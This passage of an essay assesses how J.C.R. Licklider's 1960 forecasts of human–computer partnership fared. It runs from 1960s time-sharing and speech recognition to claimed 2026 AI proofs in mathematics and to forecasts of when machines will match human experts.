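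Published predictions may make early dates look more common than they were, because people with exciting dates are more likely to publish them. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed more than 60 British and American computer scientists, and their median answer for human-level machines was 50 years. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that this survey has more respondents than the 2012 collection has pre-1980 predictions. So the study group's date was typical of what prominent people said in public around 1960, but it may not show what most researchers believed.

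### Five years to build the partnership

The five years Licklider allowed for development ended in 1965, and the main parts existed by then. Fernando Corbató and his colleagues at MIT demonstrated a time-sharing system in November 1961. In 1963 Ivan Sutherland completed Sketchpad, a program that let a person draw on a computer's screen with a light pen and then adjusted the drawing to obey rules, such as keeping two lines parallel. Licklider had asked for something very similar, a surface where a person could sketch roughly and "let the computer shape it up with precision".

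In December 1968 Douglas Engelbart showed an audience in San Francisco how to write, link and rearrange documents on a screen with a mouse, and worked on a shared display with a colleague about 30 miles away. If this was the first convincing example of human–computer partnership, Licklider's estimate that it would take five years to develop was three years too short. That is close for an estimate he gave no argument for, but he had some control over the outcome. As director of the Pentagon's computing office from October 1962, he funded a large expansion of time-sharing at MIT and gave Engelbart some of his early support.

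A loose standard for symbiosis seems fairer than a strict one, since Licklider gave the computer mainly "routinizable, clerical operations". Scientists who plotted their data at a terminal in the 1970s had already escaped most of the drudgery he recorded in 1957. A stricter reader could say that none of this was symbiosis, because Licklider also wanted a computer that would answer questions, turn a hypothesis into a model and offer relevant precedents, and Engelbart's system did little of that. By this standard, symbiosis did not arrive until the large language models of the 2020s, which is close to Grudin's later view that the partnership is only now beginning.

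### Machines alone by 1980

The study group's date was wrong. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who judged that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". The first commercially successful expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) was only just coming into use, and it configured orders for computers.

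Some military machines did act alone. In 1980 the US Navy fitted an aircraft carrier with Phalanx, a gun that could detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a person. But it was hardly solving problems, because its engineers had worked out the whole response in advance. People still made the most important judgment in June of the same year, when a faulty chip caused American warning displays to show a Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found nothing, and concluded that the alarm was false.

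A better candidate is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which American forces used in 1991 to plan transport for the Gulf War. It handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and took hours to produce plans that had previously taken weeks. DART did solve problems of military significance, but staff officers told it what had to move and then revised the results, so it is a better example of Licklider's partnership than of machines working alone.

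The estimate was about what machines would be able to do. Commanders may not want to use every ability, so officers could go on making decisions for years after machines were able to make them. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though it does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. On ability alone, machines probably met the study group's condition in the 2020s, given what they did in mathematics in 2026. That would make the estimate more than 40 years early, although nobody can name the exact year because the group never said how much thinking counts as "much".

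The prediction of 15 years of use was also wrong, since people and computers have worked together for about 61 years, counting from 1965. The looser "10 or 500", which extends to 2465, rules out almost nothing. The "fairly long interim" was a riskier prediction because it would have been wrong if machines had overtaken people in the 1960s or if computers had never become important to research, and neither happened.

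### Speech, libraries and the price of memory

Licklider made several smaller forecasts that are easier to check. He thought a working partnership would need a machine that recognized about 2,000 spoken words. He reported that specialists agreed nobody could build one in 1960, but that several organizations would happily try to do so within five years. In 1976, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system recognized about 1,000 words in a narrow task, and dictation programs with much larger vocabularies reached the public in the 1990s.

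This mistake is striking because Licklider's own field was speech and hearing. He mentioned that two or three years earlier the expected wait had been 10 or 15 years, which turned out to be the better estimate. The newer estimate came from a hope that programs could learn to recognize speech without much theory of how speech works. Later systems succeeded in roughly that way, once they had far more data and computing power.

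Licklider's forecast that "thinking centers" would appear in 10 or 15 years, between 1970 and 1975, was more accurate. The Arpanet, the Pentagon network that grew into the internet, began linking time-shared computers in 1969, and the US National Library of Medicine opened an online search service in 1971. A researcher in 1975 could use a distant computer and search a distant index, though few places offered everything Licklider had imagined. The office he had once directed helped this forecast come true as well, by paying for the Arpanet.

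Licklider was too cautious about memory. He wrote that "we shall not store all the technical and scientific papers in computer memory", because it would take billions of bits and, unless things changed markedly, billions of dollars. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, which now costs almost nothing. He also thought a corporation president would work directly with a computer only as a hobby, leaving the real work to specialists.

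Licklider expected machines to understand speech sooner than they did, and he did not expect memory to become so cheap. Both errors help explain why the partnership outlasted the 15 years he gave it. Cheap hardware put computers on many desks, and because intelligent software was hard to build, those computers still needed people to operate them.

### Who did the thinking in 2026

Mathematics now offers the best evidence that the period of human–computer partnership could be ending. In Licklider's plan, people would choose the goals, supply the hypotheses and judge the results. In three mathematical results from 2026, people and computers divided these jobs differently.

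The first came in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). People set the goal and judged the result, but the model came up with the idea.

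In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. It is the first deterministic method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a goal open for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The researchers described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Licklider had given computers the secondary role in such work, but here people took that role, at least until the result needed checking.

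The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The work was more of a partnership. In the announcement, quoted in *Re* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge says he had planned since his student days to work on the problem. He thought of combining two methods that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Then, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". As an Anthropic employee, Alpöge has a reason to praise Claude, but he was also giving away credit for the most famous result in his field, which makes his account easier to believe.

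Machines did most of the checking as well. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can test every step. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) compiled all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, and then ran a second, independently written checker on the about 1.5 million declarations behind the main theorems. Neither check found an error. According to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*), a group of independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several checkers by the day after the announcement.

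People still had to check that the theorem in the files was the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how separately written tools compared the theorem with a version mathematicians had already vetted. In Licklider's terms, people defined the criterion that the machines applied.

Nobody could yet explain the proof in full. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein started a guide with the help of three AI systems, but its second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. Licklider had plotted his graphs to find a relationship, whereas here a machine had already found the proof and mathematicians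 were doing the preparation needed to understand it.

People had posed all three problems long before any machine solved them, so none of these results shows a machine doing the "formulative" work of choosing a question that mathematicians then found important. But the machines did much more than the clerical work Licklider planned for computers, and in the spanning tree paper the machine also came up with the method. The interim period of human–computer partnership seems close to its end, at least in this part of mathematics.

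### How much longer

Forecasters disagree about whether other fields will follow. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, and progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029.

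The case for an early end to the partnership depends on how far the methods transfer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, as arguing that they should work on anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI. But few fields can check results as easily and reliably as Lean checks proofs. A new drug has to be tested in patients, and a military plan in a war. Simon's argument still applies to jobs, since people may keep working beside machines that could replace them. It applies less to Licklider's interim, which ends when people stop contributing to the main intellectual advances, even if most of them are still employed.

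Recent experience favors the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. The forecasts of company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as were those in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first estimated real progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, then raised the estimate to 75 per cent. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now, which gives some support to the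 expectation of slower change outside mathematics.

Forecasts of when thinking machines would arrive were too early in 1960 and too late in 2024. Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for such errors, which is that people can estimate how long hard work will take but not when somebody will have a new idea. Their example of such an idea was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Yudkowsky, a week before Alpöge announced that proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

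If the partnership began in 1965 and ends when Patel expects machines to match every expert, it will have lasted 65 years. Erdil's median date would make it 75 years. Both durations are more than four times Licklider's 15 years but far short of 500.
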